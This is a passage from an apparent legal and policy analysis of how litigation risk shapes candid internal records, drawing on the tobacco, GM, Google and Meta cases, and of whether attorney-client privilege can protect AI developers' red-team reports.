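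The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had settled in principle, but on 20 November the SEC dropped the remaining claims for good. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as an exercise of discretion that does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the agreed dismissal does not explain what changed after July. No court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent. Brown had still spent two years as a defendant, and security officers elsewhere may remember that better than the outcome.

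More than fifty security professionals and organisations had warned the court about the effect on candour. In their brief (Chief Information Security Officers and Cybersecurity Organizations, 2024), they objected that the SEC was using Brown's warnings to executives against him while also alleging that he had not made executives sufficiently aware of the risks. They predicted that staff would withhold tentative assessments and that security chiefs would avoid routine self-assessments for fear of what they might find. They also suggested that the lawsuit had "probably" discouraged some discussions already. They offered no measurements and wanted the case dismissed, so the brief is better evidence of what security chiefs feared than of what they did.

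### Why silence can also be costly

Economic theory offers a reason to expect the opposite. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that companies may reveal even bad news voluntarily, because their audience will take silence as a sign of something worse. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) sets out this "unravelling" argument step by step.

Suppose four developers have safeguards that stop 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of attacks, and customers know these figures but not which developer each belongs to. If no developer publishes its results, customers assume each one stops the average, 60%. The best developer therefore gains by publishing. The average for the other three then falls to 50%, so the developer at 70% publishes too. That leaves an average of 40%, so the developer at 50% also publishes. Customers can then infer that the remaining developer's safeguards stop 30%.

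The result holds only if, among other conditions, customers can verify what a developer publishes and publishing does the developer little harm. Suppose the legal risk from publishing is as bad for each developer as losing 15 points in customers' eyes. The top two still publish. The developer at 50% stays silent, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 35, while customers assume 40 if it doesn't publish, and the process stops there. Litigation risk can therefore protect the weaker half of the market from exposure.

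Customers must also know that the developer has results to publish, because otherwise its silence could just mean that it never ran the test. The argument can also fail when a company does not know what its audience wants to hear, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. In *No news is good news*, a 2016 theoretical paper on companies facing litigation risk, silence can even be a good sign. If investors expect companies to release bad news early, they reward a company that releases nothing, and a company with bad news can imitate it by staying silent.

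The conditions for unravelling fit a prepared report better than an internal record. A developer can see a test result before deciding whether to publish it, but an engineer often has to decide whether to start a log before knowing what it will contain. Unravelling might therefore lead a developer to publish its good scores without leading anyone to write down a doubt. A law can make the argument apply better to internal records by requiring developers to keep them and by allowing an adverse inference, in which a court or regulator may assume that a missing record would have been unfavourable.

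A more practical objection is that large organisations cannot work without writing. The Chief Information Security Officers and Cybersecurity Organizations brief estimates that a company may have hundreds or thousands of unresolved vulnerabilities at any moment, and notes that Facebook had received more than 170,000 reports from outside researchers since 2011. Nobody could track that many without written records. For such records V is so large that a company would keep them under almost any disclosure rule.

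The objection that firms need written records to do their work is weaker for opinions. Someone can say "I'd hold the launch" in a meeting, and the engineers can still fix the bug without a written record of that opinion. But a regulator reading the firm's records would then never see that someone had wanted to delay the launch.

Finally, a record of careful thought can help a defendant. In Viscusi's sequel, presenting the analysis as part of a programme that had improved other safety features brought the median award back to the $1 million awarded with no analysis. The share favouring punitive damages fell to 76%, from 85% in the first study, although each group had only about a hundred people, so some of the difference could be chance. Notes made at the time could also support a good-faith defence under California's SB 53.

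This defence depends on what happened after the warning. In the sequel, the unused analysis led to a median award of $3 million. A developer that replies to its researcher in writing, explaining what it fixed and why it thought the remaining risk acceptable, can show a jury that reply. But the researcher has to write the warning before knowing whether anyone will respond.

### What should differ between regulators and courts

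If this account is broadly right, the evidence from other industries should show several patterns:

1. Confidential access for a regulator should reduce candour less than access for opposing parties in court. The difference should shrink where the regulator can sue, publish the documents or pass them to prosecutors, and where showing it a document waives privilege.
2. Fear of lawsuits should change the wording of records before it reduces their number. Staff should keep logging technical faults while they move opinions about severity, blame and release into meetings or lawyers' files. A study that only counts documents would miss much of this.
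3. A duty to keep records should produce more of them under either kind of access. It should make them more candid only if someone can check them against another source, such as an inspection or an employee's testimony.
4. Staff should become more guarded when they face personal liability, even if the company's own exposure stays the same.

The first prediction matters most for AI policy and is probably the easiest to disprove. If staff write just as guardedly for a regulator that keeps their records secret and never sues, fear of litigation cannot be the main cause. Embarrassment or worry about their careers would be a more likely cause, and stronger confidentiality rules would do little to restore candour.

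## What have firms done when they expected their documents to be used in court?

Judges, regulators and outside investigators have examined how the tobacco companies, General Motors, Google and Meta handled candid internal writing when they faced or expected lawsuits. Their findings, along with leaked papers and testimony, give a fairly detailed account of what lawyers told staff, what staff stopped writing and which records disappeared.

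### Tobacco

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in the 1950s. If a company's own scientists linked smoke to cancer, plaintiffs could use their findings as evidence, and the companies gave their lawyers a good deal of control over the research.

A lawyer at Brown & Williamson, then the US subsidiary of British American Tobacco, proposed removing studies from the company's research files. In a January 1985 memo, J. Kendrick Wells wrote that he had gone through the files and marked certain studies as "deadwood". He suggested boxing them up and perhaps shipping them to the parent company in Britain, and advised that nobody in the research department should make notes or lists of what was removed. The memo was among several thousand pages that a paralegal secretly copied, which reached Congress, journalists and university researchers in 1994.

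Several tobacco manufacturers relied on attorney-client privilege. In 1992 a federal judge in New Jersey privately reviewed papers from the industry's lawyer-run "special projects" for a lawsuit over a smoker's death. His opinion, which PBS has republished, found evidence that the industry had diverted research that might link smoking to disease into these projects so it could withhold the results as privileged. But an appeals court reversed his order to produce the documents and replaced him over an appearance of bias, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Haines v. Liggett Group Inc., et al*. In a later New York case, Liggett and other parties argued that the special-projects papers contained no concealed findings, according to the U.S. District Court, E.D.N.Y. (1997).

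Later courts were less receptive to the industry's privilege claims. *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Minnesota judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick found that the companies had claimed privilege for safety research while making public statements about it, and ordered them to give him thousands of documents to review. In April 1998, the state's lawyers gained access to about 39,000 documents that the industry had withheld. Minnesota settled the next month for more than $6 billion.

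The fullest findings came in *United States v. Philip Morris*, a federal fraud case that took nine months to try. Judge Gladys Kessler's 2006 *Final Opinion* held that the companies had deceived the public for decades and that lawyers had been central to the deception. The lawyers had told scientists which research to do and which to avoid, vetted papers, devised policies for destroying documents and made baseless claims of privilege. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes her calling this "a sad and disquieting chapter" in the history of the legal profession. Many of the privilege claims failed when challenged. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *RICO Privilege Downgrades Collection* contains documents that the defendants first withheld in that case, then gave up voluntarily or had to produce.

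Kessler had already fined Philip Morris $2.75 million in 2004 for continuing to delete emails for two years after she ordered the companies to preserve them. Her final judgment required public corrective statements but no damages, because an appeals court had ruled out making the companies surrender past profits.

The tobacco industry's strategy of having lawyers control its research may have been worthwhile for a long time, given the sums at stake. Until the mid-1990s the industry had never paid damages to a smoker. But it had other advantages, including juries that blamed smokers for smoking, so nobody can say how much the lawyers' control helped.

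### General Motors

In February 2014 GM began recalling small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position on the road, stalling the engine and disabling the airbags. GM at first admitted to at least 13 deaths and more than 50 crashes, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The company had known about the faulty switch for over a decade, and its board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long to act.

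Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, described employees who took no notes at critical safety meetings. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes the reason they gave: they believed that GM's lawyers did not want notes. This is weaker evidence than a record of a lawyer giving that instruction, but the belief alone is enough to stop someone from writing. Valukas also found that the switch had passed through an "astonishing number of committees" and that he could not work out who had made the decisions. Committee members would have had the same difficulty if they wanted to know who had agreed to do what.

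GM also gave its engineers written advice about their vocabulary. On 16 May 2014 the company signed a consent order with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, and agreed to pay $35 million for reporting the defect late. A 2008 GM training presentation, disclosed with the order, listed nearly 70 words and phrases to avoid, including "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus". Engineers were to write "issue" or "condition" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

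Some of this advice is sound. A colleague can't act on the phrase "rolling sarcophagus", while saying that a part misses its specification at least makes a factual claim. But many parts miss their specifications harmlessly, and engineers need some way to flag the ones that could kill somebody.

GM employees were already avoiding certain words before the presentation. In 2005 GM sent its dealers a service bulletin about the ignition switch that did not contain the word "stall". The engineer who drafted it told Valukas that "stall" was a "hot" word because it might raise a safety concern and so suggest that GM should recall the car. A mechanic looking up complaints about stalling could easily have missed the bulletin.

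But guarded writing explains only part of the delay. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) quotes Valukas' finding that GM staff generally did not regard a stall in a moving car as a safety problem, because they thought the driver could steer to the side of the road. They did not understand that the same fault would disable the airbags. In 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version without giving it a new part number, so colleagues investigating the crashes compared older and newer cars without knowing that the part had changed. Valukas did not trace this gap in the records to lawyers' advice about litigation.

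Warning the lawyers did not help much either. GM's lawyers failed to heed warnings that the company could face punitive damages, while top executives knew few details of the defect, according to Insurance Journal (2014). ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, lists the report's other criticisms of the legal department, including a failure to raise important safety issues with more senior lawyers, and asks whether those criticisms were fair.

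Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, emphasised that Valukas had found no conspiracy to hide the facts and no evidence that any employee had traded safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. Fifteen people left the company. In 2015 GM paid $900 million to resolve a criminal case over concealing the defect from the regulator and misleading customers, but no authority fined it for its staff's failure to take notes.

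### Google

On 16 September 2008, Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, and another executive, Bill Coughran, sent staff an email known as *The 2008 Walker Memo* (Coughran and Walker, 2008). It made "off the record" the default setting for internal chat, so the system would not keep messages unless somebody chose to save them. Walker and Coughran cited "several significant legal and regulatory matters" facing Google, according to The Verge (2024), and asked staff to "think twice" before writing about "hot topics", in a passage quoted in Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)*. Employees under a litigation hold, an instruction to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, were supposed to put relevant chats on the record.

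One employee, Drake, objected the same day in a reply that became a trial exhibit. In *Business communications in a complicated world* (Drake, 2008), he wrote that he constantly used his chat history to look up links, past decisions and instructions, and expected to be much less productive without it. His email is a rare first-hand account of how such a policy harms the company itself by depriving employees of records they use in their work.

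The Irish Times' *How Google spent 15 years creating a culture of concealment* (2024) recounts that Google did not automatically preserve chats during litigation holds, as it did other documents. It left each employee to turn on chat history, and few did. In one case, about 360 people were under a hold, and Google had the technical means to save all their chats, according to Winston & Strawn's *Ephemeral Messaging and Permanent Consequences*. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) complained that Google deleted unsaved messages after 24 hours and should have suspended the deletions in mid-2019, when it reasonably expected the government to sue.

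Some Google employees clearly understood that leaving chat history off could keep their messages out of court. 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* reproduces a chat in which one declines to turn it on because "when history is on, it's discoverable". Google's "Communicate with Care" training was less consistent. One version recommended off-the-record chat over email, but Sidley's *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* describes training that seemed to discourage this because a recipient could copy the chat into a document. Another of the training's rules was to avoid communicating when angry or tired, which few people would consider improper.

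The Justice Department alleged that Google had also trained employees to copy a lawyer on sensitive business emails, add a privilege label and ask for advice, and that the lawyers often did not answer. Edelman explains in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* that plaintiffs argued these labels were a way of avoiding discovery.

Three federal judges considered these practices in separate antitrust cases. Judge James Donato (2023), in *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*, which included a suit by the games company Epic, found that Google had failed to preserve its chats and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs on the issue. At the trial that December, he allowed jurors to infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, which he considered a proportionate response to an intentional failure. The jury found for Epic.

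Judge Amit Mehta decided the case about Google's search engine in August 2024. He was "taken aback" by the company's efforts to avoid creating "a paper trail for regulators and litigants" (quoted in Edelman, *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations*). He imposed no sanction, because he had enough evidence to rule against Google without one, but warned that the company might not escape sanctions next time. Judge Leonie Brinkema also imposed none in the advertising technology case in April 2025. She thought Google's disregard of the rules on evidence and its misuse of privilege might well deserve sanctions, but she had already found the company liable on the evidence that survived.

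Google lost all three cases, at least in large part, but only Donato's jury was told it could hold the missing chats against the company. Juries do not give reasons, so it is impossible to tell whether the instruction changed the verdict. The other two rulings suggest a weakness in this kind of penalty. A judge has little need for it when plenty of damaging evidence remains, but a company that had deleted more might not have left enough evidence to justify it.

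In the advertising case, Google argued that the 2008 memo was old and had no bearing on how the company had preserved evidence for that lawsuit.

### Meta

In autumn 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave the press and Congress internal research on how the company's products affected teenagers. The company, which soon renamed itself Meta, then changed how its researchers worked, though the extent of the changes is still disputed.

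Six current and former Meta researchers took their accounts to Congress in September 2025. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, testified that researchers on sensitive subjects had to clear their plans, data and reports with an assigned lawyer at every stage (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). He said that lawyers softened or removed findings, and that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm to users so that it could claim not to know about them. He also said that after his early virtual reality studies found that some users suffered psychological harm, the company removed the questions about it from his later research. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office and other senators (2025), based on the researchers' documents, describes a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of work on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying.

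His colleague Cayce Savage studied children's use of virtual reality. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), she testified that lawyers edited survey questions and reports, decided who could read the results and never allowed her to interview anyone under 13. They also stopped her from investigating what harms children were experiencing, so she read public app reviews instead. If her account is accurate, the head of a product team could have learned more about the risks from parents' online reviews than from the company's own specialist.

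In the most serious allegation, Sattizahn testified that Meta told him to erase evidence that children using its headsets in Germany had received demands for sex acts and nude photos. Meta neither confirmed nor directly disputed the incident, but said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with privacy laws, which require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. The researchers contend that those laws did not apply because they had interviewed the child's mother with her permission.

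Meta also rejected the wider account. It told the Washington Post that lawyers advise on studies but do not approve or reject them, that they never edit results, and that research leaders decide what to study. It said that the changes after Haugen's disclosures were meant to make research accurate and useful, and that it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Savage answered that an approved study might never take place, and that the number of studies doesn't show which questions researchers could ask. She is right about the number, though it is useful evidence that Meta did not stop doing safety research, and neither she nor Sattizahn claims that it did.

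Both witnesses were openly hostile to Meta, but a court had meanwhile obtained documents written by other Meta researchers at the time. On 23 October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ruled on four of them in an *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. The four were dated between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of federal lawsuits over harm to teenagers. In two of them, researchers relayed advice from Meta's lawyers to remove material showing that the company knew of teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use it. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign mental health research because of the lawsuits, and the fourth was about changes to a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

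Williams ordered Meta to hand over all four under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications that further a crime, a fraud or, in her reading, some other serious misconduct. She found only probable cause and said she had not decided whether Meta had done any of these. Meta responded that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

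Two California courts then disagreed with her about the same four documents. In January 2026 the federal court handling the group of lawsuits found that Meta had destroyed nothing, because it still had the versions from before the lawyers' advice. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. The researchers had discussed changing the proposal for one study but apparently kept the original wording, and seven versions of the study had been produced in discovery. The presentation for executives did change, and Meta had kept the earlier slides but not produced them. The court let the lawyers' messages stay privileged but ordered Meta to produce the old versions so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed. Three days later, a state court in Los Angeles ruled that lawyers may advise on the direction and wording of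 research as long as nobody destroys or conceals evidence, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026).

The disagreement remains unresolved. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports that the District of Columbia's highest court refused in July to overturn Williams' orders, but only because Meta had not shown them to be clearly and indisputably wrong. None of the courts doubted that lawyers had suggested changes to research because of legal risk, but they differed over whether that was misconduct.

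Meanwhile, juries were reading Meta's internal research. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury that had seen extensive correspondence and reports on child safety imposed a $375 million penalty, according to WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, thought the research was so damaging because it seemed to contradict how the company portrayed itself in public. This resembles the SolarWinds case, where internal messages did the most harm when they undercut a specific public claim. Vanian (2026), in *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, concluded that such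 research can become a liability for the company that pays for it.

In August, during a trial brought by four states, Meta tried to keep Sattizahn from testifying about its lawyers. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude all of that testimony. In her view, a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which is not privileged (Daily Journal, *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight*, 2026). She also doubted that Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook.

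Five days later, before jurors had decided that case, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, and separately with Texas for over $1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that about $5 billion of the $17.1 billion depends on whether competitors accept similar terms. An independent auditor will have access to internal documents and communications that are not privileged. This gives Meta another reason to involve lawyers in sensitive research, although doing so would achieve less if other judges share Gonzalez Rogers' view of business advice.

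### Which readers did they fear?

The tobacco companies were mainly concerned about plaintiffs. They faced decades of lawsuits over deaths and little regulation of their products, and privilege would have given them limited protection against a leak to the press.

The evidence from GM is mixed on whether employees feared lawsuits or regulators. Staff who thought that lawyers disapproved of notes were presumably worried about lawsuits, but the engineer who kept "stall" out of the bulletin was thinking of a recall, which the safety regulator can order. The Google executives mentioned both legal and regulatory matters in their memo, and government agencies enforce antitrust law largely by suing.

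Meta's concerns seem to have changed over time. Savage's managers and her assigned lawyer told her that the new rules would protect researchers if their work leaked, which suggests that Meta first worried about the press. By late 2022, the lawyers whose advice Williams read were concerned about government investigators and pending lawsuits. In his *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn also recalled being warned that he might personally have to answer in public for the negative findings if he ignored the lawyers' advice.

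Regulators were thus among the readers companies feared in at least three of the four cases. All of these regulators could sue the company, penalise it or force a recall, so the cases cannot show whether staff would write more freely for a supervisor that reads documents in confidence and has no power to use them against the company.

These cases support the expectation that fear of disclosure changes how people word things and which channels they use before it changes how much work they do. Google's employees kept discussing business but moved to disappearing chats. GM's engineers still sent the bulletin, and Meta continued to run studies.

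### How common is this?

Four cases cannot establish how often companies behave this way, particularly as these became known because people had died, an employee had leaked documents or a government had sued. Courts would have had no reason to write about a company that kept frank records for thirty years and never had to produce them, or about one that successfully suppressed its records. These omissions bias the sample in opposite directions, so the overall effect is unclear.

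There is better evidence that the advice itself is widespread, from companies' own representatives. In defending Meta's privilege claim, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice argued that lawyers routinely warn staff that an opponent may obtain their documents, and that they routinely check drafts for careless phrases. They cited a guide from the Association of Corporate Counsel on how to avoid creating "the Internal Document from Hell". They said this review makes documents more accurate, for example by keeping one employee's speculation from being mistaken for the company's conclusion. Both groups had an interest in making the practice look normal, but they are unlikely to have called it routine if it were rare.

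This advice is common, but many employees go on writing as before after the training, which is why plaintiffs found so much to use against Google and Meta. Legal review improves the record when a lawyer asks a researcher to label a guess as a guess, but it does harm when it removes a finding that the researcher can support. The federal court in California let the plaintiffs compare versions to look for such changes. They could do this only because Meta's software had kept the drafts. Comparing versions would not have worked for notes that GM's staff never took or chats that Google deleted after a day.

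## How far can legal privilege shield risk work?

Google and Meta tried to use attorney-client privilege to keep candid internal messages out of court, with mixed results. AI developers who want to protect their red-team reports the same way have few precedents of their own. The closest come from data breaches, where companies have spent a decade trying to bring technical investigations under privilege.

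### What the law protects

A US federal court will treat a communication between a client and a lawyer as privileged if it was meant to be confidential, was kept confidential, and was made to obtain or give legal advice. Judge Jed Rakoff explains in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that courts apply this test narrowly because privilege deprives them of relevant evidence.

A company can consult a lawyer only through its employees, so courts had to decide which employees' communications are privileged. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the drug company Upjohn asked its lawyers to investigate payments to foreign officials, and the lawyers sent managers a questionnaire. The tax authority demanded the answers. The Supreme Court ruled that privilege covered what employees told the lawyers so that the company could get legal advice, even if those employees were not the senior executives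 who would act on it. A junior tester's answers to an AI developer's lawyers could be privileged on the same basis.

*Upjohn* also confirmed that privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so the researcher in the hypothetical case could withhold what she told the company's lawyer but not whether she bypassed the safeguards.

Work-product protection covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they reasonably expect litigation. An opponent can overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. But the company can usually show the material to outsiders who are not its adversaries without losing the protection.

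Risk work is often done too early for privilege to protect it. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, point out that a company can hardly claim to expect a lawsuit over its security before that security has failed. AI developers would probably have the same difficulty with most tests on an unreleased model. A developer already fighting lawsuits over a particular harm would have a better argument for shielding its tests for that harm.

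Under *United States v. Kovel* (1961), privilege can extend to an expert whose help the lawyer needs to advise the client. The court reasoned that a client should not lose the privilege because an accountant was present when he explained a complicated tax matter to his lawyer. An outside red team could qualify if it explains a model's failures to the developer's lawyer, since few lawyers can test a model themselves. It probably would not qualify if it tells the developer how to fix the model, because the developer would then be paying for engineering advice.

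Most disputes are about purpose, since a risk document often serves several. Many courts protect it only if legal advice was the predominant purpose, and some deny privilege if it had any other purpose. California's courts are more generous and look at the dominant purpose of the whole lawyer-client relationship. For work product, federal courts often ask whether the company would have produced much the same document if it had expected no lawsuit. A developer that needs a red-team report to decide whether to release a model would have commissioned it anyway, so the developer would struggle to protect the report under most of these tests.

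A company can also lose privilege by relying on its lawyers' advice in its own defence, because it may not quote the helpful part and withhold the rest. It can also lose privilege under the crime-fraud exception, which the District of Columbia judge applied broadly against Meta. An opponent must normally show probable cause that a communication furthered a crime or fraud and was intended to help commit or conceal it.

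### Lawyers' advice on red-teaming

Eichen and colleagues model their plan for AI red-teaming on a case about the retailer Target. After a data breach in 2013, Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another for its lawyers, and a federal court held that the lawyers' investigation was privileged. Under the plan, an AI developer would have one team test how well its model performs and another look for outputs that could create legal liability. Outside lawyers would hire any contractors for the legal testing and would not use the vendor that does the ordinary testing. The contract would state the legal purpose, and the report would connect each finding to a legal risk.

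Their examples suit the plan well. A copyright lawyer can judge whether a model's output is too close to a protected text, and an employment lawyer can say whether biased scores for job applicants amount to discrimination. Eichen and colleagues think privilege would be harder to claim for general testing that isn't tied to a particular law. They also acknowledge that no court had ruled on red-teaming when they wrote, and that the plan isn't guaranteed to work.

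### Capital One, Clark Hill and Rutter's

The US bank Capital One had done much of what such a plan requires. In 2019 a hacker stole the personal data of 100 million of its customers. The day after discovering the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. The bank and the firm then signed an agreement with Mandiant, a security company, which would investigate at Debevoise's direction. Mandiant's report explained how the breach had happened, which controls had failed and what the bank should do next. It went first to Debevoise, which shared it with the bank's legal department, its board and dozens of technical employees.

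In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing the bank. Capital One had hired Mandiant in 2015 to provide almost identical services, and had at first paid it from a budget for "business critical" expenses. The court concluded that the bank had not shown it would have gone without such a report if there had been no lawsuit. It also treated the report's wide circulation as evidence of a business purpose.

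Clark Hill, a law firm, and Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, lost similar disputes in 2021. The table compares the three with two companies that succeeded, based on Schwarcz and colleagues' account of the cases.

| Company | What supported its claim | What counted against it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One (2020) | A law firm directed the investigation | An earlier contract for nearly the same work; wide circulation | Had to hand over the report |
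| Clark Hill (2021) | It hired the investigators through its lawyers | The report gave security advice and went to IT staff and the FBI | Had to hand over the report |
| Rutter's (2021) | Its lawyers hired the investigators | The contract suggested that nobody yet knew whether a breach had occurred; the investigators worked with IT staff and reported directly to the company | Had to hand over the report |
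| Target (2015) | A separate investigation served business needs | Little | Could withhold the lawyers' report |
| Experian (2017) | The report went to outside lawyers, and the company's response team saw only a redacted version | The investigators had worked for Experian before, though on separate matters | Could withhold the report |

Courts weigh these factors inconsistently, so a company cannot be sure in advance that its report will be privileged. But several of the things that counted against the losing companies would have made their reports more useful. Clark Hill's report, for example, recommended security improvements and went to the IT staff who would have to make them. A company that wants to be sure of privilege has to give up some of that usefulness.

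The Virginia court suggested that companies use different vendors or teams for legal and business work, much as Eichen and colleagues recommend. Target ran two investigations because the payment-card companies required an independent one, so it may be a poor model. The vast majority of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed denied that dual investigations were common, and one said that many people had misread the Target case as offering a general strategy.

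### Where a red-team report would stand

Red-teaming before a release is harder to protect than a breach investigation because nothing has gone wrong yet. After the health insurer Premera Blue Cross was breached in 2015, it claimed privilege over technology audits from the previous two years. Premera had put lawyers in charge of the audits, but the court rejected the claim, calling them "normal business functions performed on a regular basis". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes testing a regular step towards release, so a court could easily describe the company's Capabilities Reports the same way.

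A legal duty to test would not necessarily make the results privileged. Schwarcz and colleagues argue that technical work doesn't become legal advice because a law requires it and a lawyer coordinates it. If they are right, a developer could not withhold the internal assessments behind its summaries to the California authorities simply by having lawyers run them. They note some tension between their view and a report by the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, which suggests that information from a legally required assessment may be privileged.

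Privilege is more likely to protect work on a narrow legal question. The restaurant chain Arby's could withhold its lawyer's exchanges with a technical consultant before a data breach, because the consultant's only job was to help the lawyer judge whether Arby's complied with the payment-card industry's security standard. The Premera court also accepted that a draft would be privileged if the company sent it to a lawyer for legal advice. An AI developer's lawyers could therefore commission a test of whether a model breaks discrimination law, or write a privileged memo about a red team's findings. The red team's own report would probably remain open to discovery.

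A developer can also lose protection for its tests by using them in court. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, investigators had used prompts to examine an AI system for the lawsuit. In December 2025 the judge agreed that such prompts were work product. But because one side planned to have witnesses testify about the investigation, it had to hand over all the prompts and outputs that its investigators and witnesses had used, including the unsuccessful attempts. *Your AI Prompts Aren’t ‘Thinking.’* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) quotes the judge's comparison that a party that supplies the numerator must let the other side discover the denominator. By the same reasoning, a developer that told a jury its safeguards had stopped 95 attacks would have to reveal how many attacks its testers had tried.

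### OpenAI's deleted books

In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis, an illegal online library. The company put them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, used these to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted both in mid-2022. Authors who later sued OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to know why it had deleted them. If staff had deleted the datasets because they knew the copying was illegal, a court might find the infringement willful and award up to $150,000 per work.

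On 1 October 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over most of a disputed set of emails and Slack messages because they did not qualify as legal advice (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025)). In one set of messages, about deleting the Library Genesis data, a lawyer's only contribution was to rename the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear", according to the ruling as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025). Google had allegedly trained its staff to include lawyers in conversations, but a lawyer's inclusion did not make OpenAI's messages privileged.

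OpenAI's messages with its lawyers about the deletion raised a harder question because the company had changed its position. In March and April 2024, its lawyers wrote that OpenAI had deleted the datasets because it no longer used them. In 2025, OpenAI claimed the reasons were privileged, retracted the earlier explanation, and finally told the authors that it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons.

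On 24 November 2025 Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege by disclosing a reason and then shifting its position. She also thought OpenAI had put its good faith at issue by denying willful infringement, and so could not withhold evidence of what it had believed. She had read a sample of the messages and considered them "likely probative of willfulness" (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025)). Her order also required OpenAI's in-house lawyers to testify (Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic Privilege Preserved OpenAI Escapes Forced Disclosure of Attorney Communications*).

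District Judge Sidney Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, set that order aside on 6 February. At a January hearing he had called OpenAI's wavering "not a good look" (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026)), but he did not think it justified a waiver. He reasoned that OpenAI revealed no legal advice by saying that nobody used the datasets any more. Denying willfulness also differed from claiming good faith, because the authors had to prove willfulness, while good faith was a defence OpenAI could choose to raise.

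Both judges rejected the crime-fraud exception. Wang reasoned that any discussion of deleting the books must have come after the alleged crime of downloading them, and so could not have furthered it. OpenAI had also recovered versions of the datasets and given them to the authors, who contend that those versions are incomplete.

Whitford (2026), in *OpenAI privilege order precludes difficult defense calculus for AI companies*, called the decision reassuring for AI companies that want to preserve privilege. But to get it, OpenAI had promised not to present a good-faith defence, which can reduce damages to $200 per infringement if it succeeds. The company may still use other facts to dispute willfulness, but it can't have employees testify that they believed the copying was lawful without risking disclosure of its lawyers' advice.

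A developer relying on the good-faith defence in California's SB 53 could face the same choice. If it cited its lawyers' approval as proof of good faith, it would probably have to let the state read their advice.

### Documents written with Claude

Rakoff's ruling in *Heppner* concerned Bradley Heppner, a financial executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Heppner used Claude to write reports on his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents from his home in November 2025. Rakoff thought no American court had ruled on such a case before.

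Judge Rakoff found in February 2026 that the documents were not privileged. It was enough that Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff also held that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Heppner did not make the documents privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterwards. Even information that had come from his lawyers lost its protection once he typed it into Claude.

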